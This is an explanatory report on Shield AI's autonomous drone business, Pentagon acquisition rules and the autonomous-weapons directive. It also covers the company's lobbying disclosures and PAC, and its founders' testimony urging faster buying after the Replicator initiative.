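# Shield AI's lobbying, its push for faster Pentagon buying, and the Replicator initiative

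## Shield AI and how the Pentagon buys weapons

Shield AI is a San Diego company that makes military drones and software that flies aircraft without a human pilot. It has run its own lobbying office in Washington since 2021, and its founders have told Congress that the Pentagon must buy autonomous systems faster to deter China. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, each cheap enough that commanders could accept losing it ("attritable" in military terms). To judge whether the company's campaign affected Replicator or what came after it, readers need to know what Shield AI sells and how the Pentagon ordinarily buys weapons.

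### The company

Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL, started Shield AI in 2015 with his brother Ryan, who had sold a wireless-charging company to Qualcomm, and the engineer Andrew Reiter. Ryan Tseng told the story in CSIS's *Shield AI’s Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD* (2025), the transcript of an event at the Washington think tank. He first thought the idea was "a dumb business", and investors mostly agreed. The first investment offer was $5 million, on the condition that the company give up its military mission. The founders refused, and about a year later they took $800,000 without that condition. Their first customer was the Defense Innovation Unit, an office the Pentagon had just set up to work with start-ups.

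Shield AI's first product was a small quadcopter that searched buildings ahead of soldiers. The Pentagon's budget for quadcopters is fairly small, Ryan Tseng told Mathews (2025) in *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield*. The company therefore moved into larger aircraft in 2021 by acquiring the V-BAT, a surveillance drone that takes off and lands vertically. In May 2025, Gary Steele, who had run the software firms Proofpoint and Splunk, replaced Ryan Tseng as chief executive, and Tseng became chief strategy officer. Brandon Tseng is president and leads the company's growth from Washington.

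Investors valued Shield AI at $5.6 billion in 2025 and at $12.7 billion in March 2026. The second figure comes from a Chinese news report, 界面's *Shield AI正就至少200亿美元估值进行融资谈判* (2026). In September the company was in talks at a valuation of $20 billion or more, according to The Information's *Defense Startup Shield AI in Talks for Valuation*. On November 5, 2026, it announced that it was raising $2.5 billion, including $500 million in debt, at a valuation of $28.8 billion, according to Stanciuc's *Shield AI buys radar maker Echodyne for $5.3B at a $28.8B valuation* (2026). The money is meant to help pay for Echodyne, a maker of counter-drone radars, and Shield AI will receive it only if that purchase closes, which the company expects in early 2027.

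Investors value Shield AI at nearly a hundred times its 2025 revenue of about $300 million. Steele's revenue target for 2028 is $1 billion. Stanciuc notes that all of the company's end users so far have been governments. Steele suspected that more than half of the 2025 business was foreign, but a valuation this high is hard to justify without large American orders.

### Flying without GPS or a radio link

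A remotely piloted drone depends on two radio links. It uses GPS satellite signals to find its position, and a data link carries the pilot's commands up and the camera picture down. The GPS signal is very weak near the ground, so even a crude transmitter can drown it out over a wide area. Jammers can also drown out the data link. With both jammed, the aircraft has no position and no instructions. Russian jamming in Ukraine sent many drones off course or into the ground, and the first V-BATs that Shield AI sent there failed as well. Those V-BATs did not carry Hivemind, the company's software for flying aircraft without a human pilot.

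Hivemind, which the company calls an "AI pilot", does the pilot's work on board the aircraft. It combines readings from the aircraft's own sensors, such as infrared cameras and radar, into a model of the surroundings, which it uses to work out where the aircraft is and plan a route. It can steer around threats and continue the task without anyone at the controls.

When Shield AI returned to Ukraine in 2024, its engineers expected the V-BAT drone to have GPS up to about 200 feet and set it to switch to another form of navigation at that height. The drone lost GPS at about two feet and flew some 60 kilometers in the wrong direction before the team tracked it down and landed it in a sunflower field. The engineers changed the software within 24 hours, and the next attempt succeeded. Ryan Tseng said at CSIS that by June 2025 V-BATs had flown more than 170 sorties in the war, all entirely without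 GPS.

That count comes from the company. Mathews had better evidence from Ukrainian documents, which showed that the V-BAT passed two trials in the summer of 2024. In one, testers tried for two days to bring it down with seven jammers. In the other, it flew a 60-mile mission through jammed airspace and found a Russian missile system, which Ukrainian forces then hit with a rocket. The drone addresses a real military problem, whatever one thinks of Shield AI's lobbying.

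Some customers buy Shield AI's V-BAT drone, which costs about $1 million. Under nearly all of its contracts with the US military, the company instead operates the drones itself. Either way, its income grows with the number of aircraft it can build and keep flying.

Shield AI also licenses Hivemind for use on other firms' aircraft. Licensing brought in about 30 percent of revenue in the year to March 2025, and the company wants that share to reach half by 2028. Licensing needs no new factory, but each sale depends on someone buying the other firm's aircraft and choosing Hivemind to fly it. At the end of 2025, the work with large contractors such as Airbus and Northrop Grumman still consisted of demonstrations that earned little. In June 2026, Shield AI (2026) announced a bigger sale, an Air Force production contract for software on the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that are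 to fly alongside crewed fighters.

This second business gives Shield AI a commercial reason to campaign for faster buying in general. Because the company hopes to put its software into everybody's aircraft, it gains from almost any rise in the buying of uncrewed aircraft, not only when the Pentagon chooses its own drone.

### One drone's way through the system

Suppose a start-up shows a new reconnaissance drone to a Marine battalion in January 2027. It works, and the marines want two hundred, but their commander cannot order the drones.

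First the Marine Corps needs a requirement, an approved document that defines what the weapon must do, such as how far it must fly, how long it must stay up, and how much jamming it must withstand. Headquarters staff write it, other offices comment, and senior officers sign it. The staff must describe a need rather than a particular product so that other companies can compete. In this example, the process takes until the spring of 2028, which would not be unusual.

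The drone now needs funding, which the Pentagon plans once a year. Each service draws up a five-year spending plan and submits it to the defense secretary's office in the summer. Early the following year, the president sends Congress a budget request for the fiscal year that starts in October. A requirement approved in spring 2028 can just make it into that summer's plan, which feeds into the request of early 2029, and can receive money from October 1, 2029. If approval comes a few months later, the request and the money are both delayed by a year.

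Congress handles the request in two separate laws. The armed services committees write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy, approves programs and sets how much the Pentagon may spend on them. The money itself comes from an appropriations act, which different committees write. Congress can therefore support the drone in the NDAA and still halve its funding in the appropriations act.

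Congress also tends to pass defense appropriations late. It passed those for fiscal year 2024 in March 2024, almost six months into the year. When appropriations are late, the government usually runs on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that continues the previous year's spending and generally forbids new programs. An old fighter jet therefore keeps its funding, while the new drone, which had none the previous year, gets none until the appropriations pass.

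If all goes well, the drone becomes a program of record, meaning it has its own approved line in the Pentagon's budget plans and will probably be funded every year. Officials still have to hold a competition, which the start-up may lose, then sign a contract and test the delivered drones. The battalion might get its first drones in 2031, four years after it asked for them.

Most of that time is spent waiting for signatures and then for the next annual cycle, and little of it goes into engineering. Jamming changes much faster than that, as the V-BAT's team learned over the sunflower field, so a factory in 2031 may be building to a requirement written in 2028 about the electronic threats of 2027.

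The Pentagon accepts much of this criticism. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an end to the additional review of requirements by a council of senior officers from all the services. In September 2026 he announced a new command for autonomous warfare, partly to deal with an acquisition system that lags behind technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). Neither step changes the budget calendar, which Congress largely controls.

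### Who pays for the wait

A large contractor can wait out those four years because other programs of record pay its engineers, and it can charge part of its research to the government as overhead on existing contracts. A start-up has to cover the wait with its investors' money. If it has 200 employees who cost $250,000 each, including overheads, it spends $50 million for every year the order is delayed. Partway through the wait, it must also ask investors for more money, when it has supporters in the Marine Corps but no sales. People in the defense business call the period between a successful prototype and a funded program the "valley of death".

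Shield AI has also faced a delay that the budget calendar didn't cause. During a test in 2024, a V-BAT tipped over, and a Navy servicemember who grabbed at it lost the tips of three fingers in the propeller. The Navy grounded the drone for two weeks. Ryan Tseng told Mathews that "many purchasing decisions were delayed" by the investigation, and the company blames the accident for 2025 revenue that fell $100 million short of a $400 million target. This is the company's own explanation of a bad year, so it deserves some caution. Still, a two-week pause in one program would hardly have affected a firm with dozens of them.

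The accident is also a reason to keep some of the slowness in Pentagon buying. Navy investigators found that Shield AI's preflight briefing lacked sufficient instructions for emergencies, and that its training for tip-overs included no practical exercises. Patient testing should catch such problems before a drone reaches hundreds of users. Congress also uses its annual votes to keep control over what the military buys. The argument that delays threaten fragile start-ups fit Shield AI much better in 2017 than it does now. The company has raised $5.4 billion in equity and employs nearly 2,300 people, so a lost year would no longer put it out of business.

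### The shortcut

An other transaction agreement is a contract, exempt from most ordinary procurement rules, that the Pentagon uses mainly for prototypes. The two sides negotiate the terms, including who owns the resulting designs and data, much as private firms would. The company can skip much of the cost accounting that the government requires of its regular suppliers, which start-ups often lack the staff to do. Congress intended these agreements largely for such newcomers, but an established contractor can also use one, typically by bringing in a newcomer for a significant part of the work or by paying a third of the cost.

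With such an agreement, the Marine Corps could order a dozen of the hypothetical drones in the summer of 2027, using research money that Congress has already appropriated. If it chose the start-up through a competition and the prototypes succeed, it may award a production contract without holding another competition, which can save a year or more.

The shortcut does not fund production, though. Two hundred drones at the price of a V-BAT would cost $200 million, which would normally need its own line in the budget and have to go through the same summer plan and the same two laws. So the shortcut gets a company to a working prototype sooner, but the company may then have to wait for production money. The exemptions also have a downside for taxpayers, because officials see less of what a product costs to make.

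The agreements can still grow large. In October 2026, Shield AI (2026) announced that the Navy had added $150 million to an existing agreement in connection with the X-BAT, the uncrewed fighter jet the company is developing.

### The rule on autonomous weapons

Armed drones are also subject to the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a human to approve every shot. It also does not ban any type of weapon, as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz stressed to Breaking Defense (2023) when the current version came out.

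The directive's requirements depend on what the machine does by itself. If a drone carries no weapon and only looks for targets, the directive does not apply. If it carries a missile and an operator picks the target, it counts as semi-autonomous and must meet design and testing standards. If it can select and attack targets without further human action, it generally needs approval from a panel of senior officials before development starts, and again before troops receive it. Exceptions include some human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming fire, and the deputy defense secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

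Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase at the center of the directive has never had a clear definition. That leaves the Pentagon considerable room to interpret it. It also makes the directive a weak explanation for slow drone buying, since most of what Shield AI has sold so far is surveillance aircraft.

The text dates from January 2023, when the Pentagon revised a version from 2012. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the defense secretary 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, so the 2023 wording is still the one to use. Some Democrats in Congress worry that the rewrite will weaken safety protocols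 and human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

Congress may settle part of this. A directive is internal policy, so a defense secretary can change it without a vote in Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027, finished in June 2026, would write the human-judgment standard and the review process into law. It would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon. The House committee's draft requires less, Liang reports, and would mostly have the Pentagon update the directive with these issues in mind.

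## Lobbying money and lobbyists, 2021 to 2026

Shield AI spent $350,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Legis1 (2026), a site that summarizes lobbying disclosures. This was a modest sum for Washington, about a sixth of what the software company Palantir spent that quarter. Shield AI's earlier spending is much less certain because the available totals contradict each other, and at least one probably counts some money twice.

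### What lobbyists have to disclose

The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995 requires lobbyists to register and report every quarter. A lobbying firm registers separately for each client and reports its income from that client. A company with lobbyists on its own staff registers as its own client and reports its expenses. The amounts are good-faith estimates, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Each report also names the lobbyists, the bills or subjects they raised, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. Lobbyists who used to work in government list their former posts, so hiring from Congress is easy to trace.

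Lobbying reports show the money as one figure for the whole quarter. Filers don't have to divide it among issues, name the members of Congress they met, or disclose what they asked for. A *Lobbying Report* (2026) from S-3 Group, a Washington firm that Shield AI has hired, lists eight lobbyists and describes their business only as "Issues addressed in FY27 Appropriations / NDAA". The report covers one of the firm's clients, which may not be Shield AI.

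Small engagements may not appear in the reports. ProPublica puts the reporting thresholds at $3,000 a quarter for a firm and $13,000 for an organization with its own lobbyists, though they rise with inflation. It also warns that some organizations report too much, for instance by including money they spent lobbying state governments.

The act also doesn't count testimony before a congressional committee as lobbying, so these reports need not include appearances there by Shield AI's founders. It doesn't count a sales pitch to a colonel who manages a drone program either, because the only military officers it covers are generals and admirals.

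### Counting the same dollar twice

If Shield AI paid Miller Strategies, one of its outside firms, $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, the firm would report that amount as income. (The delivery-drone company Zipline paid the firm that much in the same quarter, according to Legis1's report on Zipline (2026).) Under official guidance, companies should report everything they spend on lobbying, including fees to outside firms, so Shield AI's own $350,000 should already include the payment. The other $200,000 would be for its own staff and other costs. Adding the two filings would give $500,000 and count the $150,000 twice.

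In one quarter, Microsoft's lobbying spending totaled nearly $2.4 million, and its payments to outside firms for work on AI came to more than $772,000, according to Mehlman Consulting. Adding the two figures would count those payments twice and overstate Microsoft's spending by about a third.

The remedy is to use the company's own figure for any period when it had registered lobbyists on staff, and to add up the lobbying firms' income only for earlier periods. Shield AI's in-house registration took effect on January 31, 2021.

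### Why the yearly totals do not add up

Ithildin's *Shield AI*, an anonymous online dossier, puts the company's lobbying at $6.85 million from 2018 to 2024, across 100 filings. Shield AI's own reports account for $4.15 million of that, and the other $2.7 million appears to be income that outside firms reported. Actual spending was between about $4.15 million, if the firms earned all of that income after the company opened its own office, and $6.85 million, if they earned it all before. The lower end is more likely because, according to the dossier, Shield AI engaged five outside firms in 2021.

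The $4.15 million total for 2021 to 2024 is plausible on its own, but it doesn't fit the steep rise in lobbying that the dossier describes. It averages about $260,000 a quarter, and a rise from there to $350,000 a quarter in 2026 would be unremarkable. However, Ithildin elsewhere puts the company's lobbying at $50,000 in 2021 and $810,000 in 2024, and calls this a sixteenfold increase. For all of these numbers to be right, Shield AI would have had to spend about $3.3 million in 2022 and 2023 together, and its spending would then have halved in 2024.

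Ithildin's ranking of Shield AI above Palantir for the period is another reason for doubt. It would mean Palantir spent an average of less than $1 million a year on lobbying, but Palantir now spends about $2 million a quarter.

These figures do not form a reliable annual series. Their coverage is limited, as the table shows. The figures up to 2024 come from Ithildin, and the 2026 figure comes from Legis1.

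| Period | Shield AI's lobbying | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2024, company and outside firms added together | $6.85 million | Probably counts some fees twice |
| 2021 to 2024, company's own reports | $4.15 million | Plausible, but unconfirmed |
| 2021 | $50,000 | Hard to square with the $4.15 million |
| 2022 and 2023 | No reliable figure | |
| 2024 | $810,000 | Hard to square with the $4.15 million |
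| 2025 | No reliable figure | |
| First quarter of 2026 | No reliable figure | |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $350,000 | Summary of a filing dated July 9, 2026 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | No reliable figure | |

Companies had to report on the third quarter of 2026 by October 20. The figures for that quarter and all of 2025 are blank, so they are not enough to tell whether spending rose as Shield AI hired more firms.

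### The lobbyists

Shield AI's in-house lobbying team had three members in mid-2026, according to Legis1. Chip Burkhalter, the vice president for government relations, led the team, which also included Sterling McHale and Scott Nulty Jr. Burkhalter is also the contact on the company's own lobbying registration, which lists an office in Rosslyn, Virginia.

Shield AI hired Liz Williams and Company, a consulting firm in Alexandria, Virginia, in the same year that it opened the office. The firm's registration to lobby for Shield AI took effect on September 1, 2021. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Shield AI, Inc* lists the bills the firm worked on, which were the NDAAs and defense appropriations bills for fiscal years 2022 and 2023 and a broader appropriations act for 2024. The company was thus lobbying on both of the annual laws that a new drone needs. It is unknown what the firm asked for, since each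 bill covers hundreds of programs and a filing that lists one could concern a single sentence or a whole new fund.

Ithildin lists four more firms for 2021: Crossroads Strategies, J.A. Green and Company, American Defense International and C. Baker Consulting. American Defense International also has a registration for Shield AI dated April 1, 2025. If the dossier is right about 2021, the firm had already advised Shield AI before that registration.

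S-3 Group came on board in February 2025, a month after President Trump returned to office. S-3 Group's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) names five lobbyists, all of them former congressional staff:

- Matt Bravo directed floor operations for Steve Scalise when Scalise was House majority whip, and earlier worked for Majority Leader Eric Cantor.
- John Scofield was communications director of the House Appropriations Committee.
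- Malloy McDaniel advised Mitch McConnell, the longtime Senate Republican leader, and had been a floor assistant to an earlier one, Trent Lott.
- Christopher Buki was legislative director and deputy chief of staff to Representative David McKinley, a West Virginia Republican.
- Chanda Betourney was deputy staff director and chief counsel of the Senate Appropriations Committee, and had worked for Senator Patrick Leahy, a Democrat.

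Four of the five lobbyists had worked for Republicans, who controlled both chambers in 2025. None lists a post on either armed services committee, but two had worked for the appropriations committees. That experience is a sensible choice for a company whose products already exist, because the hard part is getting production money into the budget. The firm described its task as "Issues related to autonomous platforms for border and national security". The mention of the border fits Shield AI's business with the Coast Guard, which uses the V-BAT.

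Miller Strategies, Texas lobbyist Jeff Miller's firm, followed in April 2026. Congress.wiki lists his colleagues Jonathan Hiler and Natalie McIntyre on the account.

The Pentagon announced Replicator in August 2023, a year and a half before S-3 Group registered and more than two and a half years before Miller Strategies did. If lobbying helped bring Replicator about, it must therefore have come from the in-house office and the earlier consultants. Williams, S-3 Group and Miller Strategies are not known to have listed Replicator by name among their lobbying issues, but a lobbyist could raise it under the heading of either annual defense bill.

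### Did Shield AI lobby on drone exports?

Shield AI's lobbying probably covered export controls, but the evidence is thin. The Miller Strategies registration covers defense, science and technology, and foreign relations, according to LegiList, a site that indexes lobbying filings. "Foreign relations" is a broad category that could mean export rules, aid to Ukraine or something else. Congress.wiki says the work focused on procurement rules and on export controls for autonomous defense systems, but its description is a machine-written summary and may include plausible details that aren't in the filing.

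Shield AI stands to earn more from the X-BAT, its uncrewed fighter, if export licenses are easy to get, because every foreign sale requires one. Foreign customers may already provide more than half of the company's business, and the Navy's additional $150 million for the X-BAT is meant for features that would let NATO allies buy the jet. Cook (2026) reported in *Shield AI lands $150M Navy contract to advance AI-piloted fighter jet* that the company is matching that sum with its own money.

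Shield AI has no lobbying disclosure on record as specific as that of General Atomics, which makes the Reaper drone. Under foreign relations, General Atomics' report for the first quarter of 2026 lists foreign military sales of drones and the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among 35 countries to limit exports of missiles and large drones.

Legis1 claims that Shield AI's filing for the second quarter of 2026 lists no issues, which it calls a "stark omission", but the site probably failed to pick up the part of the form where the issues appear. Legis1 makes the same remark about a filing by an outside firm in its report on Sierra Nevada (2026), an aerospace contractor, and a similar one in its report on Zipline. The form also has a separate box for a quarter without any lobbying on issues, which a company reporting $350,000 in expenses would be unlikely to tick. If the filing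 really does list no issues, Shield AI has left out information that the law requires.

### How the spending compares

Palantir spent $2.08 million on in-house lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, up from $1.64 million a year earlier, according to Legis1's report on Palantir (2026). Over the five quarters to June 2026, it spent $8.54 million, more than even the inflated seven-year total for Shield AI.

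General Atomics is closer to Shield AI in what it sells. It reported $2.27 million in lobbying for the first quarter of 2026, about six and a half times Shield AI's figure for the following quarter. The gap in drone lobbying is smaller, because General Atomics also lobbies on nuclear fusion, satellites and equipment for launching aircraft from ships. Its report does not break down the total by issue. Sierra Nevada is a better match in size and has reported $240,000 to $300,000 a quarter over the past two years. By that comparison, Shield AI spends about as much as an established mid-sized contractor.

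The big AI developers spend much more on lobbying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, an average of $2.5 million each, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Their lobbying covers AI regulation in general, so the totals are a poor measure of competition for drone money. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) looked only at defense lobbying and found that nine AI firms with Pentagon business had raised their spending from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade, which is still modest beside the largest traditional contractors. Federal lobbying by all industries reached a record $5.3 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Lobbying Firms* (2026).

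If Shield AI spent as much every quarter as it did in the second, it would spend $1.4 million a year, or about half a percent of its 2025 revenue. It could still have influence on a small budget, because a few well-connected lobbyists can achieve a lot, and one line added to an appropriations act can be worth many times their fees. But nothing in its spending suggests that it could outspend its rivals in lobbying Congress.

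### The political action committee

Federal law bars companies from giving their own money to candidates, so many sponsor a political action committee (PAC) that collects donations from employees and others connected to the firm. These donations are separate from lobbying expenses. Shield AI's PAC is small. It had $53,549.76 in cash at the end of February 2026, according to the Shield AI Political Action Committee's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), enough to give ten candidates the legal maximum of $5,000 each for one election. In the first two months of the year, it raised $51,657.44 and gave $2,000 to candidates or other political committees.

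Most of the new money arrived on February 5, when at least six people gave $5,000 each, the most an individual may give a PAC in a year. They included Andrew Berlin, whom the report lists as Shield AI's executive chairman, and Peter Levine of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in the company. McHale, the in-house lobbyist, is the PAC's treasurer.

The PAC's cash had been falling before that. ProPublica's *Shield Ai Political Action Committee (Saipac)* shows $34,060 in cash on January 31, evidently of 2025, and the PAC had $10,700 left at the start of 2026.

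### Alleged conflicts of interest

Several senior Trump appointees have had financial or employment ties to young defense technology companies. POGO's examples of these companies include Palantir and the autonomous weapons maker Anduril. Ithildin makes similar allegations about officials and Shield AI's investors, but the public documents provide little support for these allegations.

The source closest to this topic is a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Emil Michael, then the nominee for under secretary of defense for research and engineering, a post that helps decide which technologies the Pentagon develops. Warren (2025) asked Michael to stay out of matters involving former employers and clients for four years, and not to lobby the Pentagon for four years after leaving. Her examples included Uber, where Michael had been an executive, and D-Wave, a quantum computing company that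 his investment vehicle had acquired. The letter does not mention Shield AI or the investment firms behind it.

On March 20, 2025, Michael promised in an ethics agreement on file with the Office of Government Ethics (2025) not to take part personally and substantially in any matter that would directly affect his own financial interests. Criminal law already required this. The agreement is addressed to a Pentagon ethics official, so it isn't a direct reply to Warren, and its general promise isn't evidence of a conflict over Shield AI.

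## What Shield AI's leaders asked Congress for, 2023 to 2025

Shield AI's president, Brandon Tseng, made written requests to Congress in statements for a Senate forum in December 2023 and a House hearing in September 2024. He wanted the Pentagon to describe its problems and let companies propose solutions, and to spend far more on software that flies aircraft. Both statements came after the Pentagon had announced Replicator, so neither can have prompted it, though they may have influenced what the government did afterwards.

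### The Senate forum

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of closed meetings on AI in the fall of 2023. Brandon Tseng (2023) wrote *U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum on National Security* for one of them. He described AI as a race the country had to win, like the race to build the atomic bomb. He wrote that China's president had pledged to reach a world-leading level in AI by 2030, and that Chinese media were comparing their country's AI pilots with Shield AI's. He argued that if the United States moved fast enough, AI-piloted aircraft could deter war on a scale not seen since nuclear weapons.

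Tseng's most concrete request was that autonomy software get its own funding from a program's first day, as an engine does. He wrote that most Pentagon programs pay for hardware and treat software as an afterthought. The Pentagon said it was spending $4 billion on AI, but he saw almost no programs of record built on it. His complaint about how the military plans aircraft is reasonable, though Shield AI's Hivemind software could fill the budget line he requested.

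Tseng also asked for "appropriate regulatory waivers" for national security AI, without naming the rules he wanted waived. He praised President Biden's recent executive order on AI for exempting some national security uses, and he wanted Congress to make the same distinction between consumer products and military systems. He held up the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons as a good example and did not ask for an exemption from it.

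### Buying solutions to problems

The House Armed Services Committee held the hearing on September 16, 2024, in Santa Clara, California. Tseng testified beside executives from Palantir, the drone maker Skydio, the vehicle software company Applied Intuition and Saildrone, which makes uncrewed boats. The audience was friendly. Chairman Mike Rogers began by disagreeing with Pentagon officials who had told him they were doing everything they could, according to the committee's transcript, *Fielding Technology and Innovation* (2026). Inside Defense reported that Rob Wittman, the vice chairman, had already suggested a faster buying track for cheap, expendable autonomous systems.

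Brandon Tseng (2024) argued in *Brandon Tseng’s Statement for U.S. House Armed Services Committee on Fielding Technology* that officials cannot write a requirement for a new kind of software they cannot imagine, and that without a requirement there is no budget. He built this argument on a line often attributed to Henry Ford, that customers would have asked for faster horses. He wrote that an army that in 1908 required a horse to eat no more than 15 pounds of hay a day would never have bought a car.

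Under Tseng's "problem-based" system, the military would describe what it needs to achieve and what stands in the way, and companies would propose solutions. He told the committee that, for a given problem, Northrop might offer its Global Hawk drone, General Atomics its MQ-9, Lockheed the F-35 and Shield AI a swarm of V-BATs. The Pentagon could then choose one or combine several.

Tseng asked in writing for a quarter of all money for research, operations and maintenance, and acquisition to go through this system within three years. Those accounts came to about $650 billion in the 2025 budget request, so a quarter would be about $160 billion a year. Operations and maintenance is the largest of them, and much of it pays for things like fuel and civilian salaries, which have little need for novel solutions. At the hearing he asked only for a quarter of "acquisition dollars", which would be closer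 to $80 billion if research counts, and said that 18 or 20 percent would still be a start.

Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, liked the idea but saw a contradiction in what industry wanted. Companies ask for a steady "demand signal" so they can invest in production, but they also ask the Pentagon to stay flexible, which means it can stop buying. Smith recalled that ten-year contracts with the rocket company United Launch Alliance had left the government unable to adapt. Tseng answered that the requirements process was the obstacle, which did not resolve the contradiction, and Smith asked again. Palantir's Shyam Sankar gave a better answer, saying that investors can do without ten-year promises if the Pentagon makes a buying decision every two months.

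Smith also put part of the blame on Congress. He said the Pentagon already has legal authority to skip much of the requirements process, but lawmakers assign its money so tightly that little is left for using that authority. If he is right, scrapping requirements would not by itself produce the orders Shield AI wants.

Requirements also protect people. "Find ships at sea while the enemy jams GPS" describes a problem well, but it doesn't cover what a crew should do when a drone tips over with its propeller running, as the V-BAT did in its 2024 accident. Taxpayers are also at risk, because officials would have to compare a swarm of small drones with a fighter jet without an agreed measure, and Tseng wanted them to pay mainly for the value of a solution instead of its cost.

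His side can reasonably reply that safety checks do not have to depend on a detailed requirement. The military can test whether an aircraft is safe to fly no matter how it bought it, and the V-BAT accident happened under the existing system. Ryan Tseng told CSIS in June 2025 that autonomous aircraft need performance, assurance and speed together, with assurance covering airworthiness and cybersecurity. He said that changing flight software can take most of a year in some American programs, and that the goal should be 24 hours from change to deployment, including tests. He also said he knew of nobody in industry who was really doing that. Until somebody does, a 24-hour cycle is a much riskier proposal than shorter requirements documents.

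### What became of the requirements system

Congress did far less than Tseng had asked. The NDAA for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, created an advisory panel on streamlining the requirements process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* (2025). The law also simplified two approval steps for the largest weapons programs. The Senate committee had proposed the panel in its bill by July 2024, so Tseng's testimony in September did not inspire it.

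The Pentagon made the bigger change. Hegseth's August 2025 order, which ended the joint council's review of requirements, also abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the process Tseng had wanted to bypass. Under the order, the council would instead rank the military's main operational problems each year, and the Pentagon planned to reserve money for solving them. This has a similar aim to Tseng's proposal, but the order set no 25 percent target, and the services still write requirements for their own programs.

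The House's draft NDAA for fiscal year 2026 had a title called "Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery", according to GovWin's *A Few Interesting Items in the Draft House NDAA for FY 2026*. A separate reform bill in Congress in 2025 opened with a title on aligning acquisition with "warfighter priorities".

Many others wanted the same reforms as Tseng, so it is hard to credit him with any of them. Smith told the hearing that he would like to eliminate half of all requirements and did not care which half, and that most of the witnesses had heard him say so before. The executives from Applied Intuition and Saildrone also backed the problem-based approach.

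### Separate competitions for aircraft and software

Tseng's other big request was that the Pentagon hold one competition for an aircraft and another for the software that flies it. Usually the company that wins a drone contract chooses the software. Separate competitions let a firm that makes no aircraft win the software contract. The Air Force was already working this way in the group of programs that includes the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Tseng praised the service for buying in small batches and keeping several companies on contract, so they still had to compete.

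The House committee had put a version of this into Section 833 of the House's NDAA for fiscal year 2025, the *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* (2024). The section required the defense secretary, as far as practicable, to use "separate, parallel acquisition pathways" for hardware and software in autonomous drone programs. Program staff were to buy the software through a faster process Congress had created for software in 2019. The hardware had to have a modular, open design so that parts and software from different companies could work together. The Pentagon would have 90 days to send Congress a plan.

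It is unclear whether Section 833 became law. The Congressional Research Service compared selected provisions of the House and Senate bills with the final act, but this section was not among them. Tseng said the Senate bill had similar language, which would have improved the section's chances.

The section was in the bill by May 31, 2024, three and a half months before the hearing, so Tseng was endorsing existing text. Shield AI's lobbyists may have asked for it earlier, but there is no public sign that they did. The company stood to benefit because every separate software competition is a chance to sell Hivemind, though the rule could also open the software on its own V-BAT to competitors.

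If the government buys a drone's airframe and software from separate companies and the drone crashes, each company can blame the other's product, and the government has to find out who is right. Giving one company responsibility for everything has also had problems. Representative Matt Gaetz complained at the hearing that only 29 percent of F-35s were fully capable, and that Lockheed's contract for the whole system left outside software firms no way to offer a fix.

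Gaetz also attacked the big contractors for hiring former congressional staff as lobbyists. He asked whether any witness would deny that the revolving door had corrupted Pentagon buying, and none did. Five months later, Shield AI hired S-3 Group, whose lobbyists include former congressional staff.

Rogers, the committee's chairman, asked the witnesses and others in their industry to bring him "specific statutory language" that would force the Pentagon to change. If Shield AI later drafted a provision, it would have been answering that request.

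### Testing the claims

Tseng's House statement went well beyond the case for better software. His boldest claim was that a military with a $25 billion budget, cheap drones and autonomy could "decimate" one with an $800 billion budget that had neither. The war in Ukraine offers some support for this. Ukraine had hardly any navy, but it used cheap drones and missiles to sink Russian warships and deny Russia parts of the Black Sea. Tseng also pointed out that a $1 million missile can destroy a $400 million ship.

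But keeping a fleet away from a coast is much easier than destroying a superpower's armed forces, and no $800 billion military lacks drones. Ro Khanna, the Democrat whose district hosted the hearing, objected that aircraft carriers, submarines and F-35s still matter. He had asked ChatGPT for the top seven things needed to fight China, and it ranked drone swarms sixth, though he did not present the ranking as authoritative. Tseng did not defend the figure. He told another member that the military needs a "high-low mix" of a few expensive systems and many cheap ones, but he also agreed with Smith that it might not need 1,800 F-35s.

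Ryan Tseng supplied the best evidence against his brother's claim. At CSIS, he and his host, Gregory Allen, noted that Ukraine was aiming to build more than 1.5 million drones a year, yet the front lines had hardly moved. Allen objected that Russia had suffered over a million dead and wounded and that Ukraine had not fallen, and Tseng accepted the point. Tseng explained the lack of movement by saying that drones achieve little unless someone can see where to send them. That is probably true, and it also supports the case for Shield AI's own V-BAT drone, which is built to find targets.

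The second claim, that American air superiority "has been eliminated", is wrong as a general statement. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran with crewed aircraft, and neither lost one. Modern air defenses and jamming have made air superiority harder to get, though. Neither side has controlled the skies over Ukraine, and Allen noted that even the Houthis in Yemen had shot down American Reaper drones at an unusual rate. The claim is more plausible near China, where air defenses are much denser, but Tseng was too certain about a war that nobody has fought.

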